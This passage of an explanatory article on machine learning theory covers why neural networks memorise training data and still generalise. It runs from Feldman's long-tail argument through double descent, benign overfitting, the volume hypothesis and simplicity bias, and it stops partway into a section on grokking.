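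Feldman calculates how much accuracy a model loses by not fitting examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation. If a subpopulation makes up a fraction α of all cases, learning its label from one example improves accuracy by about α. Since α is unknown, the calculation uses its average over subpopulations that appear exactly once. Suppose there are 50,000 subpopulations, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the training set has 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and their average α is 0.47/50,000. Ignoring them all would lower accuracy by about 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points. With ten classes the loss is nearer 7 points, since a guess is right one time in ten. The lowest possible error in this case is about 15%, so the loss is substantial.

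Feldman's argument extends to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind, its label is still the learner's best evidence, provided that labels are right more often than wrong. In a well-represented subpopulation, however, neighbouring examples show the right answer, and fitting a wrong label can do harm. The argument therefore justifies memorising rare cases at low noise rates, but not fitting every label in a noisy dataset.

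The easiest premise to doubt is that a learner needs to see an example from each subpopulation. A model that has learned good general features may recognise an unusual bird without having seen one like it, in which case memorising such an example helps little. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that memorising isolated examples is also necessary in the setting of a later information-theoretic proof, but says it is unclear how closely these theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

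### Evidence from image datasets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on real images. They used Feldman's definition of memorisation, which compares how often a network gives an example its training label with and without that example in the training set:

memorisation = P(fits the label | trained with it) − P(fits the label | trained without it)

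The average of this quantity over the training set equals the expected generalisation gap. Retraining without each example in turn would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and compared the networks trained with a given example to those trained without it.

About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random examples. The memorised group was therefore more useful than average, even though it included outliers and mislabelled examples.

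Feldman and Zhang found more direct evidence by matching individual training and test images. In 1,641 pairs, memorising the training image raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs covered only 2.9% of the test images, and most of those images depended on a single training image. In most pairs the two images looked clearly alike, as the argument predicts. Memorisation mattered far less on handwritten digits, which vary much less.

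Training methods that prevent memorisation also tend to reduce accuracy. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect the model. In results that Feldman cites, it reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. This is weaker evidence, because private training usually adds noise that can also interfere with learning common patterns. Arpit and colleagues had found that dropout could reduce the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. Feldman and Zhang reply that this did not show that networks can do without memorisation, because the networks in that experiment still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly.

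A newer result raises doubts about what the memorisation score measures. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests how well a network can predict random labels attached to its training images, a task in which general patterns cannot help. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy on these labels did not correlate with Feldman and Zhang's scores. An image can score high merely because the other training examples do not predict its label, so the score may reflect how unusual the image is more than how much the network stores about it. The paper takes the lack of correlation as evidence that reducing memorisation and improving generalisation are not directly linked.

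More data can also reduce how much an accurate model has to memorise, even though it increases the total information in the training set. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) studies several simple yes-or-no classification problems whose inputs have d dimensions. With only a few examples, any accurate learner must memorise a number of bits about them proportional to d. This requirement falls as the number of examples grows, at a rate that depends on the problem, and simple algorithms come close to the minimum.

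## Test error at and beyond the interpolation threshold

Whether fitted noise harms a model's predictions depends partly on how far the model's capacity exceeds what it needs to fit the training data. In double descent, test error rises as models approach the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which they can fit every training example, and falls again as they grow past it. The degree-nine polynomial in the first example is exactly at the threshold, with ten coefficients for ten points. The Windows on Theory blog post *Deep Double Descent* (2019) shows a degree-1,000 polynomial, fitted by gradient descent, that also passes through all its training points but stays close to the true curve.

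### The experiments that named the effect

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), although Wilson traces the effect to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989. Their clearest experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits and a two-layer network whose first layer kept its random starting weights. Training only the second layer amounted to least-squares regression on N random features. When many sets of weights fitted the data exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm.

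As the number of features N increased, test error first followed the usual U-shaped curve, then climbed to a peak at N = 10,000, where the classifier was useless. With more features, the error fell below the lowest point of the U-shaped curve, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

The norm of the coefficients peaked at the same place. In a smaller demonstration, Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with random ReLU features and rescaled the norms so that models of different sizes could be compared. The norm was 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve from the larger model was visibly smoother. With more features, more functions fit the points exactly. Some of these are smoother, and the minimum-norm rule selects them.

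In a two-layer network with all weights trainable and 4,000 digits as training data, test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and class. By this rule, Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly might take a billion parameters. But Inception V3 fitted nearly all of its random ImageNet labels with about 25 million, so the estimate is far too high. Counting parameters is therefore an unreliable way to find the threshold.

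### When longer training or more data hurts

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches an average training error close to zero. This number depends on the labels, the optimiser and the length of training as well as on the network. They conjecture that increasing effective model complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the size of the training set, but may raise test error near the interpolation threshold, where the two are about equal.

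The table summarises their main results. The ResNet18s and convolutional networks are image classifiers of adjustable width, and the transformers translate German into English.

| What increases | Model and data | Effect on test error |
|---|---|---|
| Width | ResNet18, CIFAR-10, correct labels | Levels off near the threshold, then falls |
| Width | ResNet18, CIFAR-10, up to 20% wrong labels | Peaks near the threshold, then falls |
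| Width | ResNet18, CIFAR-100, correct labels | Peaks near the threshold, then falls |
| Training time | Large ResNet18, CIFAR-10, 20% wrong labels | Falls, rises, then falls again |
| Training time | Medium ResNet18, same data | Falls, then rises |
| Training examples, fourfold | Some medium convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | No improvement |
| Training examples, from 4,000 to 18,000 | Some transformers | Rises |

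Longer training can increase test error because it raises a network's effective complexity. A large network therefore passes through the interpolation threshold during training, and if training continues, its test error may eventually fall below its first minimum. A medium-sized network only just reaches the threshold by the end of training, so stopping early is better. Stopping at the best moment usually removes double descent, but Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels.

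Adding data can raise test error because it moves the interpolation threshold towards larger models, so a model that was comfortably large enough to fit the training data may now be barely large enough. This is hard to reconcile with the total version of the container claim, under which overfitting should ease because the added examples increase the information in the data while the architecture stays the same, shrinking the surplus capacity.

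Label noise makes the peak higher, and experimenters still use it to produce double descent. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), for example, reproduces double descent over training time by giving a ResNet18 up to 20% wrong labels. But Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the underlying cause is a mismatch between the model and the true rule. They reason that flipping labels pseudorandomly would produce the same peak, even though a perfect predictor could undo the flips.

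The conjecture is only a rough guide, because Nakkiran and colleagues chose 10% by judgement as their cut-off for "close to zero" training error and cannot predict how wide the harmful range around the threshold will be. They have better evidence that the definition must include the labels and the training procedure. Wrong labels and data augmentation both move the peak towards larger networks, but the VC dimension depends on neither. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, describe a network with binary weights in which exact fits exist just past the threshold, but no tested algorithm finds one until the network is larger still.

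### Deriving the peak in linear regression

In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) calculate the whole test error curve exactly for linear regression. Each label is a weighted sum of p features plus noise of variance σ², and the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Ordinary least squares fits the model to n training examples, using the exact fit with the smallest norm when p is greater than n. For any p, the excess risk is the squared distance between the fitted and the true coefficients.

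The variance is the part of this distance that comes from fitting noise. Above the threshold, one can derive it in three steps.

1. Suppose the label of example i contains noise εᵢ. To fit it without changing the other n − 1 predictions, the model can only move its coefficients along the part of input i that is perpendicular to all the other inputs. If that part has length rᵢ, the smallest sufficient change has length |εᵢ|/rᵢ.
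2. The other inputs take up n − 1 of the p dimensions, so rᵢ² is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard Gaussians. The average of 1/rᵢ² is then 1/(p − n − 1), or infinity if p is n or n + 1.
3. The noise in different examples is independent, so the expected squared changes add up to σ²n/(p − n − 1).

Below the threshold, the same argument works with features and examples exchanged, and the variance is σ²p/(n − p − 1).

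There is also a bias above the threshold. The minimum-norm coefficients must lie in the n-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs. On average, this space contains only a fraction n/p of the squared length of the true coefficients β, and the model loses the rest. The excess risk above the threshold is therefore

σ² × n/(p − n − 1) + ‖β‖² × (1 − n/p)

The table gives the values for 100 examples with σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 1.

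| Features p | Variance | Bias | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 95 | 23.75 | 0 | 23.75 |
| 100 | Infinite | 0 | Infinite |
| 105 | 25 | 0.05 | 25.05 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

With 100 features, the model has only one direction left in which to fit each example's noise, and the input's length rᵢ in that direction is often close to zero. In 8% of cases it is below 0.1, and fitting noise of size 1 then moves the coefficients by more than 10, which changes the predictions on almost every new input. With 1,000 features, 901 directions are left and rᵢ is about 30, so fitting the same noise moves the coefficients by only about 1/30.

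The variance formulas also explain how more data can hurt. With 100 features, the variance is 1.02 for 50 examples and 23.75 for 95.

Although excess risk falls past the threshold, the largest model in the table, with 1,000 features, still does slightly worse than a model that always predicts zero, which has an excess risk of 1. The 1,000-feature model has lost most of the effect of the noise, but also 90% of the signal.

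Extra features help only if they bring in signal that the model would otherwise miss. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider a case with 40 training examples, noise of variance 0.04 and a signal of total size 1 spread over 100 features. The model uses a random subset of these features, and the signal in the omitted ones acts as additional noise. By their formula, the expected squared error, including the unavoidable 0.04, is 1.04 with no features, 25.7 with 38 and lowest, at 0.67, with all 100.

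The result is different if one knows in advance which features matter most. When the squared coefficients fall off as 1/j² and the model adds features in that order, the error is lowest at about 14 features, where it is 0.12, compared with 0.67 for all 100. The classical advice to choose a small model therefore holds in this case.

### Spreading noise over weak directions

Equally strong features cannot store noise harmlessly without also losing signal. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows what features need to avoid this loss. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along its main directions. Two effective ranks describe the directions after the first k.

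rₖ = (sum of the remaining λ) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (sum of the remaining λ)² / (sum of the remaining λ²)

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these all have the same variance, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant times n. The directions up to k* are the strong ones and those after it the weak ones. Bartlett, Long and colleagues prove that the excess risk due to noise is, up to constant factors,

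σ² × (k*/n + n/Rₖ*)

The term k*/n is the ordinary error from estimating k* coefficients from n examples. The term n/Rₖ* measures how much noise gets into predictions through the weak directions. For the model to keep the signal as well, r₀ must be small compared with n, which means the total variance must not be too large.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1, and 100,000 weak directions with variance 0.0001 each. Then k* is 10, R₁₀ is 100,000, and the expression gives σ² × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.02σ². This model has about 100 times as many parameters as examples and fits every noisy label exactly, but noise raises its excess risk only slightly more than it would for a regression on the ten strong directions alone.

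The weak directions can absorb the noise because each input has a nearly unique pattern in them. The squared length of this pattern is about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10, while the inner product of two different inputs' patterns is typically only about 0.03. The model can therefore fit the noise in a label by adding that input's pattern, multiplied by one tenth of the noise, to its coefficients. Each such addition changes the prediction on a new input by about 0.003 times the noise. The effects of 1,000 additions mostly cancel, leaving a variance of 0.01σ², which equals the n/Rₖ* term.

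The same copying slightly weakens the signal, shrinking each strong coefficient by about 1%, because the weak directions have a total variance of 10 and each strong direction has a sum of squares of about 1,000. If the weak directions had a total variance of 10,000, each strong coefficient would shrink by about 90%.

Spare capacity therefore makes the stored noise harmless, which is the opposite of what the container account predicts. If we kept only 1,000 weak directions, the model could still fit all 1,000 labels, but it would be next to the threshold and noise would dominate its predictions.

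The conditions can be demanding, however. For data with infinitely many directions and fixed variances of the form k^−α × ln^−β(k + 1), Bartlett, Long and colleagues show that the excess risk approaches zero only if α = 1 and β > 1. Many more patterns of variance work if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. The result also depends on choosing the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that under other norms, the outcome can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

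### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues divided interpolating methods into three classes, according to what happens to their excess risk as noisy training data accumulate.

| Class | Excess risk with more and more data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches zero | Minimum-norm regression with a few strong directions and far more weak ones than examples |
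| Tempered | Levels off above zero | The nearest-neighbour rule, which is wrong on 18% of new cases when chance flips one label in ten |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit, or reaches the level of guessing in classification | Minimum-norm regression that always has ten more equally strong features than examples |

In the catastrophic example the variance is σ²n/9. With σ² = 1, it rises from 11 at 100 examples to 1,111 at 10,000.

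The container argument's fourth premise, that stored noise worsens predictions, holds for tempered and catastrophic methods but not for benign ones. Mallinar and colleagues argued that ordinary neural networks trained to interpolate are usually tempered. This is consistent with Nikolaou's small interpolating network, whose excess risk did not shrink as its training set grew. In such networks, fitted noise worsens predictions, but much less than one would expect from the degree-nine polynomial.

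### Removing the peak

Regularisation can remove the peak without changing the number of parameters. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues prove in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) that for certain linear models with equally strong features, the best ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients) makes test performance improve steadily with more data or a larger model. They also found that well-tuned penalties reduced the peak in neural networks.

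In the linear example with 100 training examples, the best penalty gives an excess risk of about 0.41 with 50 features, 0.62 with 100, 0.78 with 200 and 0.95 with 1,000. At the threshold of 100 features, the unpenalised model has infinite expected error, but the penalised one does better than always answering zero. The penalty helps by leaving much of the noise unfitted, which agrees with the classical view of overfitting.

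Common training practice also hides the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally do not show double descent, and suggests that early stopping and similar techniques may be why. The reason is simpler for large language models, which can store so little of their training data that they never get near the threshold, unlike the small ones in which Morris and colleagues found a peak.

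Averaging the predictions of several models can also remove the peak in test loss. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with random labels. With ordinary training, single networks had their worst test loss at a width of 14, about 12.5 bits per label, compared with 3.3 for uniform guessing. They then trained networks with random noise added to each step, so that the weights moved among plausible settings instead of settling on one. Averaging the predictions of eight such runs gave a loss of 3.3 bits per label at the same width. When 20% of the labels were random, the averaged predictions again showed no pronounced peak.

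The location of this peak fits the bit-counting account surprisingly well. A network of width 14 has about 76,000 parameters, and the 50,000 random labels contain 166,000 bits, or 2.2 bits per parameter. That is within the range of capacities measured on random strings. However, Cheng and Spiegel tested only a few widths, and the neighbouring ones would give 4.2 and 1.1 bits per parameter. Comparing capacity with total information may therefore predict roughly where test error is highest, but it wrongly predicts that the error stays high in larger models.

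At the peak, much of the loss seems to come from relying on a single fitted network. Cheng and Spiegel prove an upper limit on excess loss, and one of its four terms is the added loss from using one fitted model instead of an average over plausible ones. They did not measure every term, and their noisy training may also fit the random labels less closely than ordinary training does. Averaging networks trained the ordinary way is a fairer test. With 20% random labels, the peak in classification error disappeared when they averaged 32 or more networks. With entirely random labels, averaging 16 reduced the peak in test loss but did not remove it.

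### Counting effective parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argued in 2023 that double descent comes from measuring model size badly. They pointed out that several of the original experiments increase size in two different ways along one axis. In the clearest case, the random forests of Belkin and colleagues, a single decision tree first gets more leaves until it fits the training set, and then the forest gets more trees. Adding leaves makes the prediction rule more complex, while adding trees smooths it by averaging. If the two were plotted on separate axes, there would be no second descent.

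A more general measure is based on the fact that many models' predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. The effective number of parameters is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over inputs and multiplied by n. For least squares below the threshold, this number is exactly p on the training inputs, but it can be quite different on new inputs. In the linear example, the model with 105 features has about 2,500 effective parameters on new inputs and the model with 1,000 features has only 11, although both interpolate and so have 100 on the training inputs. When error is plotted against the effective number of parameters on new inputs, the curve in these examples has the traditional U shape.

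*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the finding to neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, where larger networks did not necessarily use more effective parameters on test images. This supports a version of the classical view in which complexity is a property of the learned function.

In linear regression, however, the effective number of parameters on new inputs is the variance of the model's predictions multiplied by n/σ². Saying that the model at the threshold has too many effective parameters therefore only restates that this variance is too high. The effective number also cannot be calculated from the architecture and the size of the dataset, as a measure of capacity could.

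*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) proposes a measure that uses only training data and counts the directions in which changing the weights would noticeably raise the training loss. Once training loss is near zero, this count and test error both fall as networks grow. This fits the suggestion Wilson discusses, that simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights in larger networks.

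### Adding features that destroy generalisation

The classical warning still holds when the extra capacity is of the wrong kind. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, trained linear models to calculate a − b modulo 97 from 3,763 of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. The features are waves over the grid of pairs, and the models differ only in how many frequencies they include. Every model includes one frequency that is enough to give the right answer, so each can represent the rule exactly. All the training labels are correct.

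| Independent features | Features per example | Best accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,369 | 0.36 | 99.9% |
| 1,849 | 0.49 | 99.2% |
| 2,401 | 0.64 | 91.2% |
| 3,249 | 0.86 | 50.6% |
| 4,225 | 1.12 | 18.5% |
| 6,561 | 1.74 | 6.6% |

Guessing gives about 1% accuracy. Test error shows no second descent in this range, and accuracy starts to fall well before the models have as many features as examples.

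The irrelevant waves are uncorrelated with the right one over the whole grid, but in a sample of 3,763 pairs they correlate with it slightly by chance, and thousands of them together can approximate much of it. Guerzhoy and Zhang describe accidental regularities of this kind. Because all the waves are equally strong, the data have no weak directions where the accidental part of the fit could do little harm. When Kam and colleagues set all but 1,089 of the 4,225 features to zero, accuracy returned to 100%, although the number of parameters stayed the same.

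Part of the test error comes from the weight decay, which Kam and colleagues kept at 0.01 for every size. In a separate check with 2,401 features and a penalty of one millionth, the exact solution got every held-out pair right. Below the threshold, then, the model fails only when it has many features and the penalty is too strong for them. With more features than examples, the right solution is not the only one that fits, even if the penalty is reduced. The minimum-norm fit with 6,561 features would keep, on average, only 57% of a wave's coefficient and spread the rest of the fit over other waves.

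Kam and colleagues tested only one sample size and one task this way, so accuracy may collapse at a different point for others. Their preliminary runs without weight decay suggest that the larger models may memorise the training pairs first and learn the rule much later.

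## Which of the fitting solutions training finds

Kam and colleagues' largest models could represent the right rule, but training ended at a different solution. Capacity determines which solutions a model can represent, but not which of them training reaches. To settle that, the container argument relies on its third premise, which assumes that a model learns the real regularities and then uses its remaining capacity for noise.

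Researchers disagree about why training finds one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Some attribute it to gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. Others attribute it to the network, arguing that if simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights, almost any search that fits the data will end at one of them.

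### Why gradient descent finds small weights

Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on one example with inputs (1, 2) and label 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of the input, in proportion to the current error. Weights that start at (0, 0) can therefore move only along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and they stop at (1, 2), which is the exact fit with the smallest norm.

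The same holds with many examples. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero stay a combination of those inputs. Any other exact fit differs from the final weights w by a vector v perpendicular to every training input, since otherwise it would change a prediction. Because w is a combination of those inputs, v is also perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the other fit is ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger than ‖w‖². So gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution, on which the double-descent formulas are based, even though the training objective doesn't penalize large weights.

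However, the solution depends on the starting weights. Weights of (4, −2) also predict 0 for the example, but gradient descent from there ends at (5, 0), because it never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the inputs.

Gradient descent also fits some patterns much sooner than others. In the earlier regression with ten strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, the part of the training error that the strong directions can explain shrinks about 100 times faster than the rest, which is nearly all noise. When 99% of the first part is gone, the rest has fallen by less than 5%.

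In this example the model learns the rule before the noise, so the third premise is right about the order. But if the rule depended on the weak directions, gradient descent would learn it no sooner than the noise. Guerzhoy and Zhang's condition that accidental patterns be weaker than real ones applies here too.

Most of the evidence on the order in which neural networks learn comes from experiments. Arpit and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out data peaked before networks had fitted their wrong labels. Song and Ye, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, cite the same work's finding that extra capacity speeds up fitting noisy data more than fitting real data. The order may therefore depend on the network's size.

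A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to find certain solutions even though nothing in the objective favours them. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists several known cases. With squared error, gradient descent tends towards small weights. With the logistic loss common in classification, it tends towards a large margin, meaning a boundary far from the nearest training examples. In linear networks with several layers, it tends towards matrices of low rank, which have fewer independent rows and columns. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes this bias as a likely key to good generalisation but says the theory is still limited.

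### Drawing networks at random

If gradient descent were the main reason networks predict well, networks found without it should predict badly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* with a method they call guess and check. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, kept the network if it classified all the training images correctly, and otherwise drew again.

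The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of training images, so the task had to be small. The network was a LeNet, an early convolutional design, with over 10,000 parameters. It learned to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits or photographs using 2 to 32 training images. In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues point out that the same network can fit its training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so very bad solutions exist. Yet the randomly drawn networks did about as well on test images as those trained by gradient descent, and much better than linear models.

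Chiang and colleagues explain this with the volume hypothesis, which holds that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that do not. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that a larger network, VGG13, generalised far better than a linear model when trained with any of eleven gradient methods or two methods without gradients. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) measured volumes more directly and found that solutions built to fit the training data but generalise badly occupied much smaller regions.

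For the guess-and-check comparison, Chiang and colleagues used only networks with similar training loss, calculated after rescaling the weights. They say in their slides that gradient descent would do much better without this step.

Peleg and Hein (2024) argue in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the starting weights had also put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, so once the network classifies its training images correctly, the loss and its gradient are almost zero. Training then practically stops while the boundary is still close to some of the images. Guess and check avoids this problem because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant does not change which class a ReLU network chooses.

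Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks using gradient descent and 2,000 using guess and check, all fitted to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3% and guess and check stayed about the same. When Peleg and Hein continued training networks from guess and check with gradient descent, test accuracy almost always rose, although those networks already classified every training image correctly.

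Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks did better with gradient descent, while guess and check gave about the same accuracy, and needed about as many draws, at every width. The narrowest network could represent a good solution, since it reached high accuracy when trained on 400 images, but gradient descent did not find one from a few images. The extra width therefore helped training find a good solution. Extra layers lowered the accuracy of guess and check and either lowered that of gradient descent or left it unchanged, which Peleg and Hein describe as classical overfitting. They expect depth to be more useful with more data.

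### More training images

Guess and check cannot handle many more than 32 images. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) reached 600 images in ten classes by estimating how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had weights of only +1 or −1, and their method takes a random walk through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time. The more often the walk has visited a combination, the less likely it is to return. The corrections needed to make all combinations equally frequent show how common each one is among the weight settings. Some runs took over 600 hours.

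The table gives test accuracy for the smallest of the three networks, which has about 76,000 weights. The typical fitting network is the most common kind among networks that classify every training image correctly.

| Images | Number for training | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
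| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The advantage of gradient descent shrank as the training set grew, and the same happened in most of the other comparisons. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. But with 600 digits, the typical fitting network still made more than twice as many errors as the one trained by gradient descent. It is unknown whether the difference would disappear with tens of thousands of images or with ordinary weights.

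Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. The volume of weight space a solution occupies depends only on the network, while how well it generalises depends on the new data it is applied to. They suggest that simplicity connects the two. Simple functions occupy more of the weight space, and the rules behind real data are often simple.

### A built-in preference for simple functions

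Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured this preference in a case small enough to examine. Each input is a string of seven bits, so there are 128 possible inputs, and a function is a list of 128 yes-or-no answers, one for each input. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. Mingard and colleagues estimated each function's complexity K, in bits, from how far a compression method could shorten its list of answers. They then drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function it produced each time.

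With a moderate spread of random weights, the probability that a network computed a particular function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K rises roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. Functions picked uniformly at random would almost always have close to the maximum complexity.

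A slightly weaker preference would not be enough. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.8K), a random network would be about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times more likely to have a complexity of 100 bits than one of 20 bits.

Mingard and colleagues weakened this preference for simple functions to test whether it affects generalisation. In networks with tanh units, a wider spread of random weights makes complex functions more likely. They trained networks with narrow and wide spreads until each one fitted 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing. The networks with the narrow spread made far fewer errors than those with the wide spread when the rule was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

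Another of their experiments tests the container account almost directly. They let each learner keep only functions up to a certain complexity and then raised the limit, which amounts to giving it more capacity. When the limit was below the complexity of the true rule, the learners usually could not fit the training data. Above that point, the error of the learner with no preference rose in proportion to the limit, as the container account predicts, while the error of the network with the strong preference hardly changed. Surplus capacity therefore harms a learner that chooses at random among the functions that fit, but if the rule is simple, it does little harm to one that strongly prefers simple functions.

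Changing the spread of the starting weights also changes how gradient descent behaves, so the preference might not cause the difference. Mingard and colleagues address this with a calculation that involves no training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the chance that functions of that complexity fit a random training set by how often random weights produce them. This predicted well the complexities that training reached.

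On handwritten digits and photographs, widening the spread or adding layers also raised the test error, but these networks were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why high-capacity networks generalise at all. They accept that gradient descent may add useful preferences of its own, particularly by learning good features, so their claim is compatible with Peleg and Hein's results. Their measurements also give some support to Wilson's view that a soft preference for simplicity can replace a limit on capacity.

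### Random networks that fit wrong labels

A preference for simple functions should be less useful when the training labels contain noise, because no simple function fits them. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves results about this case for networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. A small network, the teacher, determines the true labels, and noise flips some of them. The learner picks the weights of a larger network uniformly at random from all the settings that fit every training label, including the wrong ones.

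As the training set grows, the error on new labels approaches the limits that Manoj and Srebro found for the shortest program that fits noisy labels, as long as the number of units stays small compared with the number of examples. With one label in ten flipped, the limit is 18% if the flips are independent of the inputs and at most about 28% if they are not. In the independent case, the network disagrees with the teacher's own answers 10% of the time, which is about the rate at which labels were flipped.

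Harel and colleagues prove the same limits for the smallest network that fits the data. This settles the question Manoj and Srebro left open for this kind of network.

The proof shows why surplus weights do little extra harm.

1. One part of the network can copy the teacher.
2. Another part can store the flips. For a large training set with 10% noise, this takes about 0.469 weights per example, close to the theoretical minimum because each weight holds one bit.
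3. The network can switch off each unit it does not need. Every unit has a scale of −1, 0 or 1, and a scale of zero makes it ignore its inputs. The weights leading into it can then take any values without affecting the answers.

An unneeded unit may have thousands of weights, but only a few settings have to be right to switch it off. The chance of drawing a network that fits therefore depends mainly on the number of units. The guarantee can still hold when a network has many more weights than examples.

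Fitted noise worsens predictions here, as the fourth premise says, but the amount depends on the noise rate, not on the network's spare capacity. The result applies only to networks with at least 16 layers, very wide layers and binary inputs. Finding such a network by drawing at random is also impractical, because with 1,000 examples and 10% noise, the chance that a draw fits the data is at most about 2^−469. However, Harel and colleagues note that error rises with the noise rate in much the same way in Mallinar and colleagues' experiments with ordinary trained networks.

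### Generalisation long after fitting

Both explanations leave out that training can move from one fitting solution to another. In grokking, a network learns to predict new cases only long after it has fitted its training set. Power and colleagues first described this in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic. A model that has stored its training examples can therefore still replace them with a rule, which we would not expect from the container account.

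Song and Ye summarise several explanations for the delay. According to Varma and colleagues, a network learns a memorising solution quickly and a general one slowly, but the general one produces the same outputs with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. Others attribute the delay to the time a network needs to learn useful features. Nanda and colleagues found that in networks learning modular addition, the general solution begins to form before test accuracy improves, so the network changes more gradually than its test accuracy does.

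### Memorising against generalising

On a simple capacity account, grokking should begin once a model is large enough to memorise its training set. Song and Ye tested this on division modulo a prime p. Dividing a by b means finding the number that gives a when multiplied by b, ignoring multiples of p. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers on half of the p(p − 1) possible questions, and varied the models' size by changing their width.

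These transformers stored only 0.785 bits per parameter on random labels, perhaps because training used dropout and strong weight decay. At that rate, the size needed for memorisation at p = 113 is as follows.

- The training set has 113 × 112 / 2 = 6,328 questions.
- The vocabulary has 115 tokens, 113 numbers and two symbols, so a random label takes log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits.
- Storing all the labels takes 6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits.
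- At 0.785 bits per parameter, this requires about 55,000 parameters.

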